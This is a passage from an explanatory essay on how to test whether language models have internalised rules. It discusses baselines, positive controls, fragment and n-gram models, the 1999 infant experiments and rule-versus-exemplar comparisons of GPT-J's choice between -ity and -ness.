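The opposite argument concludes that M hasn't internalised the rule because it failed the task. This too leaves out a premise, that M would have passed if it had internalised the rule. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence, when something unrelated to the competence may have caused it. They find that researchers readily distinguish performance from competence when a language model does well, but much less often when it does badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both errors.

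The same arithmetic applies to failures. This example again starts from even odds and assumes that a model without the rule would pass 5% of the time. If a model with the rule would pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers confidence in the rule from 50% to 5%. If the test is so awkward that a model with the rule would pass only 30% of the time, a failure lowers confidence only to 42%. A positive control supplies the pass rate for a model with the rule.

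One dispute shows what can happen without a baseline. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and that the original study had counted these impossible puzzles as failures. A program that searched every possible sequence of moves would also have scored zero on them. Failure was certain whether or not a model could reason, so those scores gave no information about its ability to reason.

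Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, reliably solved cases with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Shojaee and colleagues replied that their models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Those failures are better evidence than failures on the impossible puzzles, because a system that could apply the constraints correctly would have solved the three-pair puzzle.

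The other disputed puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves and follows a simple recursive rule. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* puts the chance that a system that can't correct its errors will give a flawless answer at $p^T$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each token right and $T$ is the number of tokens. With 10,000 tokens and 99.99% accuracy on each, that chance is below 37%. So a system might apply the right rule and still fail most of the time.

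Dellibarda Varela and colleagues shortened each answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still had trouble at around eight disks, so they concluded that the limit on output length was only part of the explanation. But the full eight-disk solution still takes 255 moves, and mistakes can accumulate over them. A system that followed the recursive rule and got 99% of its moves right would finish three disks 93% of the time and eight disks only 8% of the time, if it never recovered from a mistake. It would appear to have the rule at three disks but not at eight. One would have to look at its mistakes as well as its final score to distinguish it from a system without the rule.

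A positive control is also useless if it is tested under easier conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Similarly, *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) reports that language models' trouble with large numbers in arithmetic suggested that they lacked a basic human ability, but their scores rose greatly once researchers reduced the difficulties caused by splitting numbers into tokens.

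Such explanations can also become excuses. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models got worse at letter-string analogies when the alphabet was shuffled, and inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly. The reply may be right, but almost any failure can be blamed on some side demand of the task. Lampinen's case is stronger because he removed the handicap and the score went up.

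### The reply that a rule is the best explanation

A defender of the original argument can reply that P3 is too demanding. Scientists usually accept the explanation that best accounts for a result, without proving that nothing else could have produced it. When a model handles new cases across many tests, the best explanation may well be that it has internalised a rule. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats claims about the abilities of language models as inferences to the best explanation, and adds that an isolated failure is rarely enough to overturn an otherwise warranted inference. Zimmerman and colleagues also reason this way when they conclude that abstraction explains their results better than superficial statistics do.

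The reply is right that P3 need not be certain. But an explanation is the best only relative to its rivals, so adding another rival may change which one is best. An internalised rule easily beats n-gram counts as an explanation of correct translations into an unfamiliar code, but it might not beat a method based on similarities between embeddings, and a comparison with n-gram counts can't show whether it does.

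The probabilities make it possible to say how much an untested rival matters. Suppose that the tested baseline would pass 5% of the time, but that there is a 30% chance that M, if it has no rule, works in some untested way that would pass 80% of the time. The chance of success without the rule is then

$$P(S \mid \neg H) = 0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.275$$

and M's success raises confidence from 50% to 78%, instead of the 95% that the baseline alone would suggest. If the untested method has only a 5% chance of being the one M uses, confidence rises to 92%.

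Much of the disagreement between the rule-based and non-symbolic readings is about how much weight to give the non-symbolic one. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues, who call non-symbolic explanations unfalsifiable, concede that nobody has shown such explanations to be correct for their own experiments with the T5 language model, and that it is still unknown whether they are plausible in practice. A defender of rules may fairly give little weight to a rival that nobody has built, but a low weight is much harder to justify once someone has built a rule-free system that passes the test and that M could plausibly resemble.

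Defenders may also appeal to simplicity, since one short rule covers answers that would otherwise need thousands of stored cases. This is a reason to think, before the test, that M probably has the rule, but it doesn't make the test more informative. Someone who is 90% confident beforehand, on a test that rule-free models pass 90% of the time, ends at 90.5%. Nearly all of that confidence was there before the test, so it would be misleading to cite M's success as evidence for it.

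## Baselines that know only fragments of the examples

Psychologists built rule-free baselines of this kind in the 1990s, during a dispute over what people learn from strings of letters. In an artificial grammar learning experiment, a design that dates back to Arthur Reber's work in 1967, people memorise strings such as MTTVRX and VXVT. A hidden grammar generates the strings. It is a diagram of arrows labelled with letters, and any path from the entrance to an exit spells a grammatical string. Afterwards the experimenter tells people that the strings followed rules and asks them to judge whether new strings obey those rules. Scores have ranged from just under 60% to about 80%, where guessing would give 50%, although most people can say little about how they decide.

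Reber held that people unconsciously form an abstract representation of the grammar. The main evidence was that people can transfer what they learned to new letters. If the experimenter replaces every letter with a new one between training and test, so that someone who memorised MTVVVM has to judge BDCCCB, people still tend to score between 55% and 60%. Many researchers concluded that people must have learned rules that don't depend on particular letters. They assumed a version of the necessity premise, that nobody could judge strings in a new alphabet from memories of strings in the old one.

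### What letter pairs explain

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that people mostly remember which letters can follow which. They gave 59 students twenty whole strings to study for ten minutes. Another 30 studied only pairs of letters cut from the same strings, so they could not learn any longer pattern. Both groups then judged the same new strings. The whole-string students did better overall, but some test strings began with a letter that never begins a grammatical string, and nobody could learn that restriction from loose pairs. Without those items, the whole-string students got 59.3% right and the pair students 61.0%.

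In another experiment, everyone studied whole strings. Some of the ungrammatical test strings contained a pair that the grammar never produces, and the rest contained only permissible pairs, with one in the wrong place. The score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings that students correctly rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings that they wrongly rejected, so guessing would give zero. Students scored 19.6 on strings with impermissible pairs and 7.0 on strings with misplaced pairs. Someone who knew only which pairs are permissible would have scored zero on the misplaced pairs, so the students had learned a little more. Most of this extra knowledge seems to have been about which pairs can begin a string.

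Perruchet and Pacteau also estimated how well a person could judge the strings from knowledge of pairs alone. They had 58 other students study the strings and then say which of the 25 possible pairs they recognised. A simulated judge that rejected any string with an unrecognised pair scored 18.5 on the strings with impermissible pairs, close to the real students' 19.6. The researchers had adjusted the recognition threshold so that the judge rejected about as many strings as people did, but this alone couldn't make it reject the right ones.

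Pairs alone can't explain transfer, however, because BDCCCB contains none of the old pairs. Perruchet later questioned whether transfer was real, partly because people with no training sometimes scored as high.

### Matching fragments across alphabets

Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, accepted that the better-controlled studies had found genuine transfer, but showed that knowledge of fragments could produce it. They wrote deliberately simple programs, which they called toy models. During training, a toy model stores every pair or every triple of adjacent letters in the training strings. Some versions also record which fragments start or end a string, and others store only those starting and ending fragments. At test, the model searches for a translation of the new letters into old ones that makes every fragment of the new string match a stored one.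 The translation must be one-to-one, so each new letter stands for the same old letter throughout the string, and no two new letters stand for the same old letter. If such a translation exists, the model accepts the string.

Suppose a model has stored only the pairs VX and XV and has to classify BFBF as good or bad. If B stands for V and F for X, the string becomes VXVX. The model has stored both pairs in this string, VX and XV, so the string counts as good. BFFB contains the pair FF, which could only match a stored pair of identical letters. The model has stored no such pair, so no translation works and the string counts as bad.

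A model that stores only pairs of letters often accepts too many strings. If the training strings are VXX and XVV, it stores VX, XX, XV and VV, and accepts any string made of two distinct letters. A model that stores triples has only VXX and XVV. It accepts BFF, which can be mapped to VXX, and rejects BFB, which can only be mapped to VXV or XVX. Because both training strings follow the ABB pattern, this model accepts ABB triples in any alphabet and rejects ABA ones, although it has stored only those two strings.

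In most of these experiments, half of the test strings are grammatical, so the model must label exactly half of the strings grammatical. If too many strings pass its test, it rejects some of those at random, and if too few pass, it accepts some of the others at random. With 25 grammatical and 25 ungrammatical strings, a model that initially passes all the grammatical strings and 15 of the ungrammatical ones gets 62.5% right on average.

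Redington and Chater ran the models on materials from published transfer experiments, including those by Brooks and Vokey, by St. John and Shanks, and by Altmann, Dienes and Goode. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for people and for the best model of each type.

| Transfer experiment | People | Best pair-based model | Best triple-based model | Model that stores whole strings |
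|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Vokey | 56 | 50 | 69 | 52 |
| St. John and Shanks | 59 | 50 | 72 | 48 |
| Altmann and colleagues, Experiments 1 and 2 | 55 | 58 | 66 | 48 |
| Altmann and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 58 | 63 | 70 | 69 |
| Altmann and colleagues, Experiment 4 | 65 | 54 | 59 | 61 |

The pair-based models stayed at chance on the materials of Brooks and Vokey and of St. John and Shanks, while the best triple-based models did much better than people. Every version that stored all the triples beat people on both sets, so the bias in a model's favour from picking the best of several versions matters little here. The failure of the pair-based models also fits Gomez and Schvaneveldt's 1994 finding that people could transfer what they had learned to new letters after studying whole strings, but not after studying isolated pairs.

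Altmann and colleagues' Experiment 4 is the exception. People studied sequences of graphic symbols, then judged sequences of written syllables and got 65% right. The best model, which stored whole sequences, got 61%, and no fragment model did better than 59%. From this experiment alone, one might reasonably conclude that people had learned something that fragments don't capture.

Redington and Chater point out that, in their comparisons generally, the models had a harder task than people did, which weakens that conclusion. People in this experiment had one change of vocabulary for the whole test, whereas the models had to find a new translation for every string. Someone who works out the translation once can keep using it, and working it out can be easy. Suppose a person remembers only that the training strings began with MS, MV or VX, and then sees JDHBHF, BFHHHH and JBHFJ. If none of these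 starts with an illegal pair, J must be M, because two different letters follow it at the start of a string. B follows J there and can also begin a string, so B is V. That makes D an S and F an X. If the old alphabet had only five letters, H must be the remaining one, R, so BFHHHH is VXRRRR.

Once a model has the translation, it should score almost as well as it does when the letters never change. With unchanged letters, the models that stored all the triples scored 83% on the materials of Experiment 4, and those that stored all the pairs scored 89%, well above the 65% that people reached. So the exception is poor evidence for rules. But this reply relies on a prediction, because Redington and Chater report no scores for a model that keeps its translation from one string to the next.

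### Fragments as the null hypothesis

Redington and Chater propose that research on rule learning use fragment models as its null hypothesis, the default explanation that a result has to rule out before it counts as evidence for something more elaborate. By that standard, the 59% that St. John and Shanks observed is not evidence for abstract rules, because models without such rules do better on the same strings.

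It doesn't show that people use fragments, either. The models outscored people in most of the comparisons, and Redington and Chater suggest that people remember fewer fragments than the models do. That is plausible, but a model with adjustable memory could be made to match almost any score below its maximum, so such a match would be weak evidence that people use fragments. Redington and Chater also admit that it is hard to imagine transfer results that would refute fragment models as a class.

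Redington and Chater also propose that learners might do the abstracting during the test. Transfer requires some sort of abstraction, since the old and new strings share only a pattern. But one person who studies VXSSV might store only the pattern 1-2-3-3-1, while another might store the letters and notice the pattern only when comparing them with BDCCB. Both will accept the new string. To tell these learners apart, Redington and Chater suggest asking people to state what they know, or testing them with a task that gives them no reason to look for rules, such as saying whether they have seen a string before. Even a correct statement would leave some doubt, because people might work out the rule in order to answer the question.

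The toy models may not be entirely free of rules. They require a letter to keep the same translation throughout a string, and this requirement applies to any letter and distinguishes BFF from BFB. Redington and Chater reply that nobody in the field seems to count this kind of matching as abstract knowledge. Whether that reply is adequate depends on the claim being tested. The models had the matching procedure before training, so they are a fair baseline for the claim that people learned a rule from the strings, but a poor one for the claim that people can apply general operations to symbols, since the models can do that too.

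### The infants and the networks of 1999

Much the same dispute arose over the experiment with seven-month-old infants that Gary Marcus and colleagues published in 1999. Each infant heard sixteen different triples of syllables three times each, either all ABA or all ABB. The experimenters then played triples of new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*, and measured how long the infants looked towards the loudspeaker. The infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar.

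Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. In the original triples, the consonants always went from voiced to unvoiced and back, so Marcus and colleagues chose syllables without that cue. ABB also contains an immediate repetition and ABA doesn't, so they compared ABB with AAB, since both contain one. The infants still told the patterns apart.

Marcus and colleagues argued that a learner that only tracks which syllables occur together could not tell new triples that fit the training pattern from those that don't, because the new syllables had never occurred in training. They also trained a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a trace of what came before, to predict the next syllable. It did well on the training triples and badly on the new ones. They concluded that infants learn rules over variables. Their argument overlooks learners that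 store particular syllables and match patterns only at test. A toy model of this kind that had stored *ga ti ga* would accept *wo fe wo* and reject *wo fe fe*.

Other researchers responded with their own networks. According to Alhama and Zuidema, Altmann and Dienes, two of the psychologists behind the transfer experiments, gave a network separate units for the new syllables. After training, they froze some of its weights and let the others keep changing during the test, which is one way for a network to abstract at test. Its predictions were closer to the correct syllables on triples with the familiar pattern than on triples with the other pattern. Marcus objected that the network switched back and forth between the two patterns if its most active output unit was taken as its answer.

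Seidenberg and Elman first trained a network on 120 syllables to signal whether each syllable was the same as the one before, and then on triples of both patterns, with feedback. On new syllables, its output stayed below 0.01 for ABA and rose above 0.6 for ABB. The infants, however, had heard only one pattern and received no feedback. Marcus also complained that the training signal followed a rule, "if X equals Y then 1, else 0". Seidenberg and Elman replied that a rule in the training signal doesn't put a rule in the network. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the network lacked a rule.

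Three other teams built some way of detecting repetitions into their networks. Such a network may show how a brain could carry out a rule, but it can't serve as a non-symbolic baseline, because its designers supplied the comparison that the rule needs.

Alhama and Zuidema find that the debate lacked an agreed standard of success. The infants' looking times show that they could tell the patterns apart, but not that they could have completed a triple. Most of the networks met a similarly weak standard, such as a smaller error on the familiar pattern, and the teams measured success in different ways. Alhama and Zuidema recommend testing models both on telling the patterns apart and on predicting the right syllable. A network that can only tell the patterns apart may still explain what the infants did, but it doesn't match a model that completes triples, as Llama3-70B does.

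The review also notes that some researchers have had trouble reproducing the infants' result and that similar experiments with other syllables found no effect, so details of the sounds may matter. The infants already had seven months' experience of language, whereas most of the networks started from random weights. A network's failure after the same brief training is therefore weak evidence of what it could learn with comparable experience.

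### Networks that learn equality

Geiger and colleagues held their networks to the stricter standard of completing ABA sequences with new items. Their simplest network receives two items as lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and has to decide whether they are identical. One layer of units between input and output is enough, as they demonstrate with weights chosen by hand. For each position $k$ in the lists, one unit computes $\max(0, a_k - b_k)$ and another computes $\max(0, b_k - a_k)$. The next layer adds up the results:

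$$s = \sum_k \big[\max(0, a_k - b_k) + \max(0, b_k - a_k)\big] = \sum_k |a_k - b_k|$$

The total is zero if the items are identical and positive if they differ, whatever the items are.

Training might never find such weights, so Geiger and colleagues also trained networks from random starting points. The equality network needed more than 1,000 examples to become almost perfect on new items. For the ABA task, they repeated the 380 sequences possible with 20 items until the network had processed tens of thousands of examples, whereas the infants had heard 48 triples.

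The researchers then reused a trained equality network for a harder problem, in which two pairs match if the items are identical in both pairs or different in both. They connected three copies by hand, one to compare the items in each pair and a third to compare the results. With no further training, the combined network did better than chance, so what the original had learned about equality applied to some extent even to the outputs of its own copies. Within 2,000 training examples, the combined network was nearly perfect.

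Geiger and colleagues regard these networks as non-symbolic because nobody gave them an operation for comparing symbols, but training may have produced a rule before they were tested. The hand-made solution could pass Davies's test for a common cause, although Hahn and Chater would deny that it contains a rule. They could add that $s$ is a distance, so two almost identical items get almost the same response as two identical ones, whereas a strict rule would treat the almost identical items as different.

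Geiger and colleagues grant that a defender of symbols could say the networks had learned symbols, though they think this would confuse the original debate. They also cite studies in which trained networks had internal states that act like the variables of a rule. The networks' success refutes the claim that a network can learn equality only with a built-in operation for comparing symbols, but their scores can't show whether the trained networks lack the rule. That question is easier to answer for a toy model, because one can list everything the program has stored.

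### Counting word sequences

For language models, the usual baseline with contents that one can list is the n-gram model, which Zimmerman and colleagues used for their invented languages. If $c$ stands for the preceding $n-1$ words, the probability that it gives to the next word $w$ is

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{count}(c\,w)}{\text{count}(c)}$$

If *the tired dog* occurs 50 times and *slept* follows it 10 times, a 4-gram model gives *slept* a probability of 20%. When a sequence never occurs in the text, the model typically backs off, meaning it drops the earliest word and looks up the shorter sequence. A 2-gram model is in effect a list of pairs like Perruchet and Pacteau's, but with words instead of letters and a count for each pair.

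Such counts predict much of what language models do. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 snapshots of language models taken during training. They tried to predict the log probability that each model gave to a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The fit peaked early in training, when these three measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. It then declined, most of all for the largest models, but after the first steps of training the measures always explained at least half of the variation.

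These are correlations, and a system that had learned the rules of grammar would also favour common phrases, since most common phrases are grammatical. More abstract knowledge could account for some of what the correlations leave unexplained. The largest models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the later period, after the fit had declined.

Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* uses more flexible counts, based on templates that keep some words of the context, drop others and allow any word in certain positions. After *the tired dog*, for example, one template uses counts of the words that followed *the [any word] dog*. The best-fitting template's top prediction matched a transformer's in 79% of cases for a collection of children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia. But Nguyen chose the template for each case by comparing its prediction with the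 transformer's, which a baseline can't do, and calls the result a description, not an explanation.

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests 5-gram models and 14 language models on the same set of more than 12,000 sentence pairs in 33 languages. The pairs concern words such as *ever* and *anymore*, which usually need a negation or something like it. For example, "She doesn't smoke anymore" is fine, but "She smokes anymore" is not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so chance is 50%. The 5-gram models averaged 63.2%.

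The 5-gram model comes much closer to the language models in some languages than in others. In Finnish, it got 89.5% and the twelve multilingual language models averaged 90.9%. In Czech, it got only 52.8% and the language models averaged 90.3%. The language models' Czech score is therefore good evidence that they use more than local word sequences, but their nearly identical Finnish score is hardly evidence of this. The gap is almost as wide in English as in Czech, with 62.3% for the 5-gram model and 98.5% for the language models.

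One reason for the gap is the n-gram model's narrow window. In "No guest who arrived after the first course ever complained", a 5-gram model predicts *ever* only from *after the first course*. Changing *No* to *A* makes the sentence ungrammatical but doesn't change that prediction. Güven and colleagues found that the multilingual models, too, had particular trouble with pairs that n-grams can't solve. The models may be using local sequences to solve the other pairs, or the pairs that n-grams can't solve may be harder for any system.

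Widening the window doesn't help much by itself, because most long sequences occur once or never. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with tree-grams, which combine neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree instead of counting whole sequences. On simple children's stories, tree-grams predicted the next token about as well as language models with the same context, up to a window of about eight tokens, and far better than other n-gram methods. With windows of up to 32 tokens they fell behind deep transformers, though Das and colleagues say better training might close the gap. Tree-grams also learn embeddings and pass them through several layers, so we can no longer list what they have stored. It becomes harder to be sure that such a baseline contains no rule as its predictions improve.

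Plain n-gram counts are not a serious rival explanation when the answer depends on words outside the window, or on items that never appeared together in the text. After *ga ti ga de ko*, an n-gram model with no counts for these syllables in sequence can only fall back on how common each one is. A language model that reliably answers *de* must be using something other than these counts. But a toy model could store the complete triple from the prompt, compare *de ko de* and *de ko ko* with it, and accept only *de ko de*. It would get every problem of this kind right, so even a perfect score on them could not distinguish a language model from the toy model.

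## Rule-based and example-based models fitted to the same data

When a rule-free program passes a test, a language model's success on that test is poor evidence that it uses a rule, but does not settle which method it uses. Researchers can investigate this with two comparison models, one known to use rules and the other known to use stored examples. They fit both to the language model's training data and give all three models the same new items. Where the two comparison models disagree, the language model's answer counts in favour of one of them.

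Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, did this for GPT-J, a 2021 language model with six billion weights. They chose it because it was trained on a public text collection, the Pile. They studied how it turns adjectives into nouns using two common English endings, *-ity* and *-ness*. Some kinds of adjective nearly always take the same ending, as when *selfish* becomes *selfishness*. Others vary, so *sensitive* usually becomes *sensitivity* but *attractive* becomes *attractiveness*.

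### How the two models choose an ending

The rule model is the Minimal Generalization Learner. *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* (Albright and Hayes, 2003) used it to argue that speakers learn many rules of varying reliability. The model first treats each pair of present and past forms as a separate rule, then merges rules that have something in common. In an example from the supplementary information to a study of past tenses by Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020), the model uses *ring–rang* and *stink–stank* to form a rule that changes the vowel before an *ng* sound. Adding *swim–swam* widens the rule to cover other nasal consonants.

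Each rule's confidence score is the number of words it gets right divided by the number it could apply to. For the invented verb *splive*, one rule adds *-d* and is right for 698 of 712 verbs, or 98%. Another turns *splive* into *splove*. It is right for *drive*, *strive* and *dive* (with the past tense *dove*) but wrong for five others, including *arrive*, so it scores 3/8, or 37.5%. The learner lowers these scores somewhat, mainly for rules with few examples, and applies the matching rule with the highest score. This learner can serve as a positive control.

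The example model is the Generalized Context Model, an exemplar model that compares a new word $i$ with every known word. In the version that Rácz and colleagues use, the support for an ending $C$ is

$$S(i, C) = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} e^{-d_{ij}/s}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_{ik}/s}}$$

where the top line adds up the similarity of $i$ to the stored words that take the ending $C$, and the bottom line does the same for all stored words. The distance $d_{ij}$ is the cost of changing one word into the other. Adding or deleting a sound costs 1, and replacing a sound with a similar one costs less. The setting $s$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. If $s$ is 0.4, the value that Albright and Hayes used, a word one step away counts about 150 times as much as a word three steps away. With the 0.9 that Rácz and colleagues preferred, it counts only nine times as much.

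Each model has a type-based version, which counts each distinct word in the training data once, and a token-based version, which counts every occurrence.

### GPT-J's answers to invented adjectives

Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives (such as *tegornable*, *friquish*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*) for each of four endings. They checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns that could be formed from them occurred in the Pile. They then gave GPT-J each adjective in 12 prompts, some with an instruction to turn it into a noun and others with little more than the adjective and an arrow. They took the noun to which GPT-J gave the higher probability as its answer.

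The table gives the number of different nouns of each kind in the Pile and the share of GPT-J's answers that each model predicted, averaged over the prompts.

| Adjective ending | Nouns in *-ity* | Nouns in *-ness* | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Examples, types | Examples, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 11,081 | 1,034 | .893 | .893 | .893 | .893 |
| *-ish* | 0 | 1,502 | .997 | .997 | .997 | .997 |
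| *-ive* | 4,508 | 2,438 | .658 | .662 | .622 | .688 |
| *-ous* | 1,372 | 2,450 | .657 | .613 | .610 | .703 |

The scores in the first two rows are identical because all four models always chose *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*. A program with only those two instructions would have scored the same, so GPT-J's regular behaviour on these words is not evidence for either rules or examples. Hofmann and colleagues point out that most earlier studies looked at highly regular parts of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, where the two accounts make the same predictions.

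The adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* are more informative, because the rule and example models agreed on only 54% of them. For *pepulative*, the rule learner and the type-based example model chose *-ity*, while the token-based example model and GPT-J chose *-ness*. The rule learner applied its most reliable matching rule, which adds *-ity* after *-tive*. The type-based model chose *-ity* because the Pile has 88 *-ity* nouns from adjectives in *-lative* and only 27 *-ness* nouns. But *manipulative* is a close neighbour, and *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times against 26 for *manipulativity*. These two nouns count equally in the type-based model and cancel out, but they strongly favour *-ness* in the token-based model.

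The token-based example model matched GPT-J best overall. For *-ous*, it predicted 70.3% of GPT-J's answers, significantly more than the 65.7% predicted by the better rule model. For *-ive*, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that Hofmann and colleagues don't mark as significant.

### Does a rule handle the regular words?

GPT-J might still use a rule for regular adjectives and examples for the rest. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince proposed a similar mixed account of human speakers, in which the mind stores irregular forms such as *sang* but produces regular ones such as *walked* by rule.

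Hofmann and colleagues tested the mixed account by looking at word frequency. They argued that if a rule produces *selfishness* each time, the word's frequency in training shouldn't matter. They extended the study to ten adjective endings and used real adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two possible nouns. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the log probability of the noun that occurs minus that of the noun that doesn't. Confidence was higher for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer. This held for every ending and every prompt, even for *-ish* and *-less*. Frequency made the most difference for endings such as *-ive*, where the two nouns compete. The amount of competition accounted for 75% of the variation in the size of the effect.

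Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of the adjective classes by rule. Their results count against the theory that regular words are never stored. But a network can store *selfishness* and also have a rule for adjectives it has never seen, just as networks trained on arithmetic can keep memorised answers alongside a general method. Any model that predicts text well must also give common words more probability than rare ones, however it handles new words.

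A system with both a rule and a memory could even produce the whole pattern. Suppose it stores the share of a class that takes *-ness* and weights this share as heavily as ten sightings of a noun. In an evenly split class, five sightings of a *-ness* noun raise its estimate for that ending from 50% to 67%, and 200 sightings raise it to 98%. In a class where 99% of adjectives take *-ness*, the estimates are 99.3% and 99.95%. On the logarithmic scale that Hofmann and colleagues used, confidence grows more than fivefold between five and 200 sightings in the split class, but by only about half in the regular one. Frequency therefore matters everywhere, and most where the endings compete, even though the system uses a general statement about the class.

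Language models may well combine evidence in this way. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, asked whether GPT-2, an earlier language model, relies more on evidence about a word in a particular context when that context is common, and more on evidence pooled from other contexts when it is rare. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, report that it does. They add that this isn't evidence of a separate abstract rule either, because pooling can result from how a network spreads what it learns over shared weights.

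### Small margins and missing rivals

The example model's advantage is small. With 50 adjectives in each class, the .046 gap for *-ous* amounts to about two adjectives and the .026 gap for *-ive* to about one. If the 54% agreement figure applies to the token-based pair, those two models disagreed on 46 of the 100 variable adjectives. GPT-J's answers would then have matched the example model on about 26 of the 46 and the rule model on about 20.

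The result also depends on how the models count words. If both count types, the rule model does better on both endings (.658 against .622 and .657 against .610). The example model does better only when both count tokens. The finding may therefore reflect GPT-J's sensitivity to common words as much as its use of examples rather than rules. The rule learner applies only the most reliable matching rule. A rule model that combined several matching rules, and gave more weight to those supported by common words, might have fitted GPT-J better.

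Even the best model failed to predict about 30% of GPT-J's answers on variable adjectives. Some of these answers may be unpredictable, since GPT-J can change its answer from one prompt to another while each comparison model gives only one. But both models also work from the sounds of words, whereas GPT-J works with pieces of spelling and may also use meaning, so its method could be unlike either of them. The comparison shows which of the two is closer to GPT-J, but that model may still describe it poorly.

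Evidence from GPT-4, a newer model, is weaker still. The University of Oxford's press release, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, extends the conclusion to ChatGPT. In the preprint of the same study, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) reported how well the comparison models predicted GPT-4. For *-ous*, the token-based example model scored .800 and the token-based rule model .760, a difference of two adjectives. For *-ive*, they scored .500 and .480, so neither did better than chance. The researchers couldn't fit the comparison models to GPT-4's training data, which are secret, and they had to ask GPT-4 for its preference instead of reading off probabilities.

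The phrase "like humans" also needs qualifying. When 22 English speakers judged the same adjectives, the type-based example model matched their majority choices best, scoring .760 for *-ive* and .640 for *-ous*. GPT-J scored .632 and .503, and GPT-4 .440 and .400. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalise over types and the language models over tokens. But the speakers hardly agreed with each other on these two endings. Their agreement was .096 for *-ive* and .054 for *-ous*, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the majority choice is an unreliable standard.

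Comparisons of the same two models have also not yet shown clearly which method people use, if they use only one. In Albright and Hayes's experiments, the example model was worse at predicting how people form past tenses, partly because it favoured implausible answers based on a single very similar verb. Rácz and colleagues found almost no difference. On an index where .5 is chance, the rule model scored .586 and the example model .581, and each explained some answers that the other didn't.

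Researchers could make the test harder for the example model by using new words that do not closely resemble any old word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), which studies the choice between variants of a form, such as *a* and *an*, describes a way to do this with newer models, including Llama 3.2. Its 500 invented words are points in the model's embedding space and have no spelling. In Llama 3.2, their average similarity to the nearest real token was .23, compared with .68 for real words, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Regular answers to such words could hardly come from one or two close neighbours, although they might still come from weak similarity to many words.

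### Memorisers that seem to learn classes first

Another way to compare the accounts is to track a language model during training, as Jian and Manning (2026) did with the smallest version of GPT-2 in *Humans and transformer LMs*. They measured how the words it predicted after verbs such as *give* and *sell* differed from those it predicted after verbs such as *go* and *walk*. Differences between verb classes appeared before differences between verbs of the same class. The order was reversed in a baseline they built that only counted which words followed each verb. They concluded that abstraction plays a key role in how language models learn.

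Houghton and Kapatsinski replied with simulated learners that store what follows each verb separately and share nothing between verbs. After $n$ observations of a verb $v$, such a learner estimates the probability of the next word $t$ as

$$\hat{P}_v(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t \mid v) + k}{n + kV}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 words. The setting $k$ works like a number of imaginary sightings of every word before learning starts, so a learner with a large $k$ changes its estimates slowly. With $k$ at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in 98% to 99% of runs. With $k$ at 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70% of runs and differences between individual verbs in only 17%.

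The difference between the two measures explains the reversal. The class measure depends only on whether a verb is closer to verbs of its own class than to the others, while the measure for individual verbs requires the average distance within a class to exceed a fixed threshold. A large $k$ makes all the distances smaller, so they cross the threshold later, but it needn't change which verbs are closer together. The order is therefore not evidence of abstraction, since pure memorisers can produce it too.

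The simulations, which used artificial verbs, show that the baseline Jian and Manning used was only one of a family of models, but they don't show that GPT-2 is a memoriser. A comparison model with an adjustable setting has to fail at every plausible value before its failure counts against the whole approach. The same caution applies to GPT-J, because Hofmann and colleagues ran the rule learner at its default settings, and changing them might eliminate a gap of one or two adjectives.

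### Rules that a language model states

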